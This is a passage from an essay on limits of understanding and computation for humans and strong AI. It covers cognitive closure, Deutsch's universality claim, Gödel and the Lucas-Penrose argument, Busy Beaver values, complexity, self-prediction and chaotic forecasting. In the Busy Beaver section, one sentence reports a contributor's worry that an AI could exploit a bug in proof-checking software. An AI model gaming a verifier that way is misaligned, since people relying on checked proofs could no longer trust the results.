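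Anyone can do this calculation, and physicists can build the apparatus and confirm the result, but the result is hard to picture. A ball that can roll down either of two channels is no less likely to reach the bottom than if only one were open. Ripples on a pond give a partial picture, because they cancel out where a crest meets a trough, but they don't arrive at a detector one at a time.

Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists combine partial pictures of quantum mechanics. Students learn to think of the atom as a small solar system, find out where the comparison fails, and move on to a better one. Different mathematical versions of the theory suggest different comparisons. One version, which uses Wigner functions, looks much like ordinary probability except that some values are negative. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts eventually develop a feel for what a result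 should be before they calculate it. So even imaginative access seems to improve gradually with practice, although perhaps nobody will ever have all of it.

They also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens would have been wrong, since people now understand it with brains that have changed little since then.

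This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of closure. But the history of science is a biased sample, because it includes only theories that somebody managed to think of. If there were ideas no human could form, the record would look the same. The successes show that humans can understand far more than their minds evolved to handle, but leave open whether they can understand everything. Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas may never be fully represented or understood, but conclude that it is premature to say which.

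### The argument from universal computers

Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, while humans may be more like a universal computer. Such a computer can run any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the much bolder claim that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

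Deutsch's argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a very simple machine with unlimited tape could carry out any computation. Turing based this machine on a human clerk working with pencil and paper, so a person with enough of both can carry out any computation too. Deutsch also holds that a computer could simulate any physical process. The thinking of an alien or a machine is a physical process, so a person could in principle carry out the same computation. The other mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for that with their own computers. Deutsch concludes that no explanation is permanently out of human reach. He regards the claim that part of the world is beyond explanation as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

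If Deutsch is right, people and a strong AI could understand all the same ideas. The AI could be far ahead for a long time, but only because it learned faster and had more information to draw on.

Searle's Chinese room is an obvious difficulty. Suppose the man in the room ran a program that duplicated the reasoning of an alien physicist. He could write out the alien's theory correctly, symbol by symbol, and understand it no better than he understands Chinese. Some philosophers reply to Searle that the man, his rules and his papers together form a system that understands. Even if they are right, the understanding belongs to the whole system, and the man is only one part of it. He might ask the simulated alien to teach him the theory, but that would work only if a human mind can understand the theory, which is the original question.

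Deutsch thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that this process can reach any explanation. He doesn't claim that following rules is the same as understanding. Turing's result doesn't establish this kind of universality, which is separate from the universality of computers. A laptop is a universal computer (apart from its finite memory) because it can load other programs, but a chess program running on it will never fill in a tax return.

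So the human brain could be universal while the mind that runs on it is not. People are much more flexible than a chess program, since education can give them new concepts and ways to reason. But they have to acquire these through the abilities they already have, and can't simply load an alien's way of thinking. Any closure would then come from a mind's functional architecture, not its substrate, so two machines with identical chips could be closed to different ideas.

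### The cost of a finite life

Turing's machine has unlimited tape and time. A person who did one step of arithmetic per second for 100 years without sleeping would complete about 3.2 billion steps, which a single computer chip can do in about a second.

Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, has about eight billion adjustable numbers. To produce one token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them, or about 16 billion steps. Doing this by hand at one step per second would take about 500 years (own calculation), so a person can run a language model in principle but not in practice.

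Deutsch would say that this is a shortage of speed and memory, which people can remedy by using a computer. A computer can help a person get the answer, but it is less clear that it can help them understand it, because its extra speed and memory don't become part of the person's own thinking. If an explanation had a million parts that had to be considered together, a person could look up any part and still never see how they all fit together. They might summarise the parts in groups, but some explanations may not have a good summary.

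A machine would have much more speed and memory of its own to work with, though never an unlimited amount. This would be a real difference from humans even if Deutsch were right about what is possible in principle. (Some clearly stated problems have no general method of solution on any computer, however long it runs, but that is a limit of a different sort.)

### A proof that nobody can read

A very long proof is a good test of whether running a computation is enough for understanding. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2016), the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

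There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, or about 10²³⁵⁵, so the program could not try them one by one. It ruled out huge groups of colourings at once, but the proof still took about 200 TB. At 25 characters per second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read that much text (own calculation).

Mathematicians understand the question this proof answers, its method and the program that checks it. None of the ideas in the proof is closed to them in McGinn's sense, because they could follow any single step and only can't go through them all. The proof fits Deutsch's account quite well, because the obstacle is speed and memory, and a computer overcame it.

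But people who accept the result still don't know why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular. A faster mind could read the whole proof and might still not know why, since it would have seen each group of colourings fail without finding a common reason. It would understand more than people do only if there is a shorter explanation, and nobody knows whether there is. If there isn't, the enormous list of cases is the only reason the colouring fails, and the lack of a satisfying explanation is not a defect of human minds.

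### What a machine might inherit from human text

A machine without a human brain could still be closed to the same ideas as humans, because most of what it learned might come from people. Language models learn by predicting text, nearly all of it written by people. If humans lacked some concept, nothing they wrote would use or explain it. The machine could then acquire a human limit along with human knowledge, as may have happened with the compressed scale for numbers.

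In McGinn's terms, the machine would learn from authors whose concepts all came from perception, introspection or mathematics. It might become extremely good at combining those concepts but never acquire a different kind. Someone who had learned about colours only from books by people who could not see red would be in a similar position.

There are some reasons to expect a machine to get further than this. Text contains measurements as well as ideas, and a model that learns to predict the next entry in a table of temperatures may find a pattern that the person who copied out the table never noticed. A machine can also learn from cameras, experiments and simulations, where the world, not a human author, determines the right answer. And human text includes mathematics, which has already taken people far beyond what they can perceive.

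Artificial networks seem to form groupings that people have no words for. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram writes that researchers often find clusters of similar activity inside a network, which he calls "emergent concepts". Human languages have roughly 30,000 common words, while a present-day network can easily have millions of these clusters, most of which match no existing word.

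However, having no word for something is weak evidence that people can't grasp it. People have no words for most cloud patterns because they have never needed any, and they could easily invent some. Wolfram himself asks whether the clusters are useful concepts or only by-products of how a particular network compresses its data. A cluster would count as an idea closed to humans only if the machine could use it in new situations and people could not learn it even with good teaching and tools.

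Fodor's view implies that some ideas will be closed to any machine, however it is designed, but not that they will be the same ideas that are closed to people. If they differ, people and machines could help each other. A machine might find a pattern that people would never have looked for, and people might notice a question that the machine could not have formulated. Training the machine on human text would reduce this benefit, because it would make the machine's blind spots more like human ones.

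### Larger brains

According to Wolfram, a cat has about 100 million neurons and no language that combines words into sentences. Humans have about 1,000 times as many neurons and do have such a language. He asks what another thousandfold increase, to 100 trillion neurons, might make possible.

Some of his answers simply extend what people do now. A mind with a larger brain could know more words, so it could say in one word what takes people a phrase. It would communicate faster, but it would need longer to learn the language and might find it harder to adjust a meaning slightly by changing a word or two. With a larger working memory, it could follow sentences with more nested clauses. And because it could know many subjects, it could spot analogies between fields that no single human knows well enough to compare.

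Greater abstraction would be a more interesting gain. People often perform actions on objects but less often think about actions in general. The programming language Wolfram designed has a function that takes any operation and lists the results of repeating it. With doubling, starting from 1, it gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With "the mother of", it would give a person, their mother, grandmother and great-grandmother. Other functions can operate on functions of this kind, and further functions can operate on those. In Wolfram's experience, people take months or years to get used to each level of abstraction before they can move to the next.

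He thinks a larger brain would probably reach higher abstractions. But he also reports that most of the higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he has understood them, and that the same patterns of reasoning usually work again. If this is generally true, larger minds would have more ideas than humans, but not kinds of ideas that humans could never learn. This is one person's impression, though, and it has the same bias as the history of science, because it covers only the abstractions he came to understand.

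Wolfram also thinks there are things a larger brain of the same design would not do. Brains reduce a great deal of information to a single stream of decisions. A mind whose thoughts could branch, develop separately and merge again would need a different architecture, not just more neurons. Some processes also have no shortcut, so the only way to find their outcome is to work through every step. Brains of any size can function because the world contains enough regularities that allow shortcuts. A larger brain could exploit more of these regularities, but there would always be other processes that have no shortcut.

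People might still be able to talk to such a mind. Wolfram expects that it could give them a rough version of its ideas, as an adult can to a five-year-old. He also compares people in that position to a dog that overhears a philosophical discussion and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". The two comparisons suggest very different limits, because the child will probably understand the full version one day and the dog never will.

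### Knowing about what nobody can imagine

In an essay on what humans can discover about things they can't even conceive, Wolpert (2022) considers the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions about the world or even conceive of a question. This example makes Dennett's remark that the monkey isn't baffled by electrons less reassuring. The ideas most thoroughly closed to humans wouldn't baffle them either, because nobody would be able to ask about them. That people understand the questions about consciousness may show that consciousness isn't one of these ideas, but it can't show that there are none.

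Wolpert argues that language has greatly increased people's abilities but may not have freed them from such limits. He has the same doubt about mathematics, because mathematicians, like other writers, use finite strings of symbols, and this may restrict what mathematics can express. The parts of the world that mathematics describes so well may just be the parts that such strings can describe.

This doubt applies to machines as much as to people. A digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols, so replacing neurons with chips would not remove the restriction. Wolfram considers whether a mind could use a continuous range of concepts, such as everything between "cat" and "dog", but points out that nobody knows a general way to make such concepts fit together as symbols do. That might be because nothing better than symbols is possible, or because minds like ours would fail to think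 of it.

A machine could provide some evidence about human closure. Suppose it correctly predicted the results of a new type of experiment for years, and nobody could learn to do the same or follow its reasoning, even with its help. People would then know they were missing something. They could check whether it was closed to them or only very long by seeing whether they understood each part of the machine's reasoning separately. People do understand each part of the 200 TB proof. If they could not understand even one small part of the machine's reasoning, after every attempt to teach it to them had failed, McGinn's kind of closure would be the better explanation. The test would not detect ideas that are closed to the machine as well.

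## Limits set by logic and computation

A mind can understand every idea in a question and still have no general method for answering it. One example is the question of whether a computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can answer this correctly for every program. His proof doesn't depend on the computer's material, speed or design.

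### The program that defeats its checker

Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and after a finite time it correctly reports either "stops" or "runs for ever". In modern terms, the proof that there can be no such checker goes like this:

1. Write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of another program as its input.
2. Contrary uses the checker to find out what that program would do if it received its own text as input.
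3. If the checker reports "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker reports "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Give Contrary its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary stops, Contrary loops for ever. If the checker reports that Contrary runs for ever, Contrary stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so it isn't perfect. An improved checker fails too, because anyone can build a new Contrary around it.

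The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from settling a particular case. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" could be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and its designers could keep extending it to recognise new kinds of endless loop.

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps with no new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop for ever. A larger computer could therefore determine whether it will halt by counting its steps. But even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states (own calculation), so this method is useless in practice.

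### What a set of axioms leaves open

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that meets three conditions. The system must be consistent, meaning that a statement and its negation are never both provable. A mechanical procedure must be able to check its axioms and proofs. The system must also contain a modest amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication. Any such system has statements about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from its axioms.

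A short argument connects this to halting. Suppose a system proved only truths and could settle, for every program, whether the program stops. A checker could then go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found either a proof that the program stops or a proof that it doesn't. This would be a perfect checker, which Turing showed to be impossible. (The argument assumes that the system proves only truths. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough.)

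Some useful systems don't meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, in which a mechanical method can settle every statement. The same is true of a standard version of Euclid's geometry.

A statement is only ever unprovable in a particular system, although people often take Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that some truths are unprovable outright. Goodstein's theorem is an example. It concerns sequences like the one that starts with 4. Writing 4 as 2², changing every 2 to a 3, and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next number is 60, and the sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence, from any starting number, eventually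 falls to zero. The one that starts with 4 takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which is weaker than the methods Goodstein used.

A machine could adopt stronger axioms too, but it would never finish, because each new system has its own unprovable statements. Using a program to choose the axioms would not remove this limit, because the program and the axioms together would amount to another formal system. Like human mathematicians, the machine would need some reason to trust a new axiom it could not prove.

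### Do people escape Gödel's limit?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's limit applies to machines but not to people. If he was right, strong AI is impossible. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his argument roughly as follows. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has fixed assumptions and fixed operations, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence for that system that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. A person can see that it is true, but the machine will never produce it. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only makes a different machine, with a new sentence of the same kind.

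The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. It can't prove that its own system is consistent, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows. To do better, people would have to be able to see whether any given system is consistent, including whichever one describes their own reasoning.

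Experts sometimes misjudge whether a formal system is consistent, even when they designed it. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had designed. The logicians Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not settled policies. People try to correct contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system in ordinary logic can prove anything. This is a reasonable description of people, but a machine could also withdraw a claim when it found a contradiction, and people don't correct contradictions they haven't noticed.

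He also pointed out that people can prove a system consistent from outside. Gerhard Gentzen did this for arithmetic in 1936, using methods that go beyond arithmetic, but those methods have to be consistent too. When asked whether Gentzen's proof had made him more confident in classical mathematics, the logician Alfred Tarski answered, "Yes, by an epsilon", meaning by a tiny amount. It also isn't clear how people could step outside their own minds to prove them consistent.

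The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that puts Lucas in the machine's position: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Anyone else, including a machine, can assert it consistently, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version of the argument that doesn't require examining a particular machine. According to a summary quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures all his reasoning. He knows his reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F. He therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though F′ was supposed to contain everything he could work out from the assumption that he is F.

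This is a real contradiction, but it doesn't show which assumption to give up. Penrose gives up the assumption that he is F. He could instead give up the claim to know that his reasoning is sound. If he were a formal system, Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect him to lack that knowledge.

Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are equations in whole numbers that nobody could ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he admitted that his theorems don't prove it. Lucas and Penrose argued that they do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that their arguments fail. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. A strong AI that could read its own program would know which machine it was, but it still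 couldn't prove its own consistency.

### A number that no program can compute

The Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how quickly these limits appear, even for very small Turing machines. Such a machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, one cell at a time. For each of its n internal states and each symbol it may read, its rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. When started on a tape of zeros, some n-state machines run for ever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before stopping.

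S(n) is a definite whole number for every n, but no program can compute it for every n. If one could, a program could check whether any n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. No program can do this for every machine. For the same reason, S(n) eventually grows faster than any function a program can compute.

| States | Most steps before stopping |
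|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown, but more than 2↑↑↑5 |

In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the value of S(4) in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, mostly of people without academic posts, proved that value in 2024.

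There are 21¹⁰ five-state machines, or nearly 17 trillion. The collaboration reduced these to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that would behave in the same way. Its programs settled nearly all of them automatically, each handling a large family of machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by watching it run. The collaborators checked the whole proof with Coq, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that in July 2026 volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, a similar system, with help from the AI model Claude.

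The lower bound for six states, 2↑↑↑5, is far too large to picture. 2↑↑4 is 65,536, and 2↑↑65,536 is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is 2↑↑65,536. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that nobody could write out even an earlier, much smaller bound by putting a digit on every atom in the cosmos. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that 10↑↑10,000,000 grains of sand could fill about 10↑↑10,000,000 universes. Dividing a number that large by the number of grains in one universe makes no noticeable difference to it.

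Besides its size, S(6) is hard to find because nobody has determined whether some six-state machines ever stop. On 30 October 2026, one list still had 1,303 of these unsettled machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra will almost certainly never stop, but nobody has been able to prove that it won't.

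### Where the axioms run out

S(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic can prove the value of S(n) for only finitely many n. If it could do so for infinitely many, a program could search the system's proofs for the value of S at some number larger than n. Since S never decreases, any n-state machine still running after that many steps would never halt. The program could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

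People have found specific values of S(n) that can't be proved in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. They design a Turing machine that goes through every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose the machine has n states and ZF could prove that S(n) equals some number k. If ZF is consistent, the machine would still be running after k steps, and ZF could prove this too. Together the two proofs would show that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

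The remaining work is to make the machine smaller. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives 432 as the record from August 2025 and lists four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026, the last with 215 states. So if ZF is consistent, it can prove the value of S(5) but not of S(215), and nobody knows exactly which value between them is the first it can't prove.

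Two of the October designers used ChatGPT. The last three records come with computer-checked proofs that people wrote with AI help, but contributors to BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* warn that these results haven't been peer reviewed. One contributor also worries that an AI could exploit a bug in the proof-checking software.

The true limit may be much lower. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF can't determine the value of S(20), and the enormous new bound on S(6) later made him wonder whether ZF already fails at seven, eight or nine states.

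A strong AI could use stronger axioms than ZF and settle more values of S than people have. It might also be much better at finding proofs. But no AI could have a fixed method that finds every value. Settling more values could still matter a great deal, because proving some of them would mean solving famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who proved the value of S(25) would have to settle whether that machine stops.

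### Searches that take too long

Many problems have a general method for solving them, but it takes far too many steps. Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices and a machine has to try every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. Doubling the machine's speed therefore lets it handle one more choice in the same time. A millionfold gain in speed adds only about 20 choices, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

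It is very different if the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² (own calculations):

| Steps available | Largest n at 2ⁿ steps | Largest n at n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 39 | 1 million |
| 2 × 10¹² | 40 | 1.4 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 59 | 1 billion |

Computational complexity is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with n, the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, finding a seating plan in which no enemies share a table may be hard, but checking one is easy. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, although most computer scientists think not. If every NP problem were in P, there would be methods for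 a huge range of searches that took far fewer than 2ⁿ steps as n grew, though they might still be slow in practice.

New kinds of hardware might help somewhat. A quantum computer could search 2ⁿ unstructured combinations in about 2^(n/2) steps, which would roughly double the n it could handle. As far as anyone knows, it could not complete every search in NP in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

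Even if P and NP are different, it only follows that these problems are hard in the worst case. Particular cases can be much easier, like the red-and-blue colouring problem, which had a structure that a program could exploit. Approximate answers can also be much easier to find. Finding the shortest route that visits every town on a map is hard, but a method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. So complexity doesn't prevent a strong AI from planning routes much better than people do, but it may prevent the AI from always finding the best one.

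### Minds that nobody could run

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that theories of the mind often require impossible amounts of computation. Some philosophers, for example, treat a rational person as someone whose beliefs are all consistent with one another. Testing n independent propositions for consistency with a truth table takes 2ⁿ lines, one for each combination of true and false. By Cherniak's figures, a computer that checked each line in roughly the time light takes to cross a proton could have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines since the Big Bang. That is too few to finish the table for 138 propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines.

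A computer a million times faster could handle about 20 more propositions. Cherniak estimates that a human mind contains roughly three million items, counting words, facts, memories and skills.

The truth table is a particularly slow method, and modern programs can often test much larger sets of propositions by ruling out many lines at once. Cherniak's figure therefore shows that a theory can't just assume a mind checks all 138 beliefs, not that checking them is impossible. Some idealised reasoners are even less realistic, because they always know whether a conclusion follows from their premises. Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in general, so these reasoners would need an ability that no computer has.

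A machine could still be far more consistent than a person. Three million beliefs form about 4.5 trillion pairs, which a computer could compare in 75 minutes at a billion pairs per second. But three beliefs can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" can't all be true, though any two of them can. At the same rate, checking every set of three would take about 143 years, and every set of four over 100 million years (own calculations). A strong AI would probably have to rely on quick methods that sometimes go wrong, as Cherniak thinks people do. He also suggests that keeping beliefs in separate compartments is useful because it stops one mistake from spreading to everything else.

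Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the resources a computation needs can change the philosophical question. For example, some philosophers argue that good conversation is no evidence of intelligence, because a machine could in principle converse convincingly by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation so far. But with 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁷¹⁵ possible strings of 500 characters (own calculation), so no such table would fit in the universe. A real machine that converses well must use a much more compact method, and it is reasonable to ask whether that method amounts to thinking.

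Aaronson also used complexity to explain what it means to know a number. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the next prime after that one" also specifies exactly one number, but nobody would claim to know which. Aaronson suggested that the difference is that people have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but not of the second. On this view, knowledge depends partly on having a fast method, so a strong AI could know many things that people can only describe, even if both started with the same facts.

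### Forecasting one's own choice

A machine can't always forecast its own behaviour, even when the behaviour is simple. Suppose it has to announce whether it will press a button in the next minute, and its program makes it do the opposite of whatever it announces. Its announcement will be wrong however intelligent it is. This is the halting proof again, with the machine as both the checker and Contrary. People who are determined to prove their own forecasts wrong are in the same position.

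The difficulty disappears if the forecast can't affect the act. Another machine could predict the button press, provided it did not reveal the prediction. A machine can also forecast its own act correctly by deciding what to do and then doing it.

A forecast can affect the result and still be right. Suppose a machine estimates how long a job will take, and a longer estimate makes it work faster. If the job takes 80 minutes minus half the estimate, an estimate of 60 minutes is wrong, because the job takes 50. But an estimate of 53 minutes and 20 seconds is exactly right. The button example has no such solution, because the only possible forecasts are yes and no.

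A machine also cannot predict its own decision by running an exact copy of itself, because the copy would start by running another copy, and so on without end. It needs a shortcut, such as a rough model of its own habits, and that model can be wrong.

David Wolpert proved a very general version of this limit in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). He considered any device that can be set up to answer a question about the world with a yes or a no. Such a device can infer a fact, in Wolpert's sense, if every yes-or-no question about that fact has a setup that guarantees the right answer. The device need not be a computer or have a finite memory. No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If a device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes.

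Wolpert also showed that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. If they could, someone could set up device A to give the same answer as device B, and B to give the opposite answer to A. The two answers would then have to both match and differ. So two strong AIs could not both be infallible at predicting each other, however much each knew about the other's design. The theorem doesn't rule out one of them being infallible about the other, or both being right nearly all the time.

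## Limits set by information, prediction and distance

Unlimited computing power and energy would not remove every limit on a machine. A machine can know only what its evidence supports, so it may be unable to tell which of two theories is true. Even with the right theory and good measurements, it may be unable to predict far ahead. If its parts are far apart, it can't act as a single agent as quickly as each part can act alone. A machine could be close to one of these limits and far from the others.

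### Evidence that fits more than one theory

The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 could continue with 32, if each number is double the last, or with 31. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, and at most 31 for six. A machine that has only the first five numbers can't discover the sixth by thinking harder. It needs another observation, or a reason to expect one kind of rule rather than the other. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

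A strong AI would still have a large advantage over people. It could think of more theories that fit the evidence, work out where their predictions differ and choose the experiment that best distinguishes them. But it would have to get the missing information from the experiment's result. A yes-or-no result provides at most one bit, so picking out one of a million equally likely theories takes about 20 such results, however well the AI chooses its experiments.

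Some theories can't be told apart by any experiment. In Newton's physics, a universe at rest looks exactly the same from inside as one in which everything moves in the same direction at the same steady speed.

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, but how simple a theory is depends partly on the language used to describe it, as Bennett's argument about interpreters showed. Suppose two machines halve a theory's initial weight for every extra bit in its description. In the first machine's language, theory A is 10 bits shorter than theory B, and in the second's it is 10 bits longer. The first machine starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of A, and the second with about 1,000 to 1 against. Each time they observe something that A predicted with certainty and B gave a 50% chance, both machines double their odds for A. After 20 such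 observations, even the second machine favours A by about 1,000 to 1. But if A and B always make the same predictions, no observation can bring the machines to agree.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem from the earlier argument about trade-offs also shows that a learner needs assumptions. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of N possible inputs, giving 2ᴺ possible rules. A learner sees the right answers for m of the inputs and has to predict the rest. If every rule counts equally, every learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs is exactly 50%.

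The proof works as it did for three-bit strings. Whatever the m answers are, 2^(N−m) rules fit them. For any unseen input, half of these rules assign 0 and half assign 1, so a strong AI would predict the answer no better than chance.

But this average is mostly over noise. Describing a rule by listing its answers to 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than one rule in 10¹⁵⁰ has a description half that long, by the counting argument used earlier for large numbers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that real problems come disproportionately from these rare simple cases. They argue that neural networks are biased toward simplicity too, and found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it "misguided" to assume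 that any observation is equally possible at any point.

A general learner doesn't need a special design for every subject. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a single bias towards simplicity is enough for all problems with structure, and they describe a method that does well on these problems under reasonable assumptions.

We can therefore conclude very little from the theorem about how intelligent a machine could become in a world like this one. It does show that the machine, like a person, would have to assume some structure before it could learn any. Neither could use past regularity to prove that the world will stay regular, because that inference already relies on regularity.

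### Errors that double every day

A machine may know the right theory and still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give the time for which a forecast remains reliable as

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

where δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent.

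If errors double every day, T is log₂(Δ/δ₀) days. For example, if a forecaster can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees and the initial error is 0.1 degrees, the error doubles five times before it reaches the limit, which takes five days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, and making them a million times more accurate would add about 20. Adding 100 days would require measurements about 10³⁰ times better.

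Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. Even a perfect simulation would magnify the initial error as fast as the real system does. The machine could keep its forecast up to date by taking new measurements, but Cecconi and colleagues show that it would need new information at a steady rate. In this example, the rate is one bit per day for each independent direction in which errors grow.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

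By 2019, forecasters could skilfully predict day-to-day weather outside the tropics and polar regions about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how much further forecasts could reach by running a leading weather model many times from nearly identical starting states (*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*). Reducing the initial uncertainty to a tenth of its usual size extended the forecasts by up to five days.

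Beyond that, the forecasts had little in common. In January 2016, northern Europe had a severe cold spell while temperatures in most of the United States were normal or slightly high. One of the 15-day forecasts, which started from a state almost identical to the others, instead predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in the United States. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the limit on forecasting is probably about two weeks, even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements.

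The formula has no such limit, since each further improvement in measurement adds more time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is worse than this, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the idea with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in smaller features and double twice as fast. The gain is therefore only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and the total approaches

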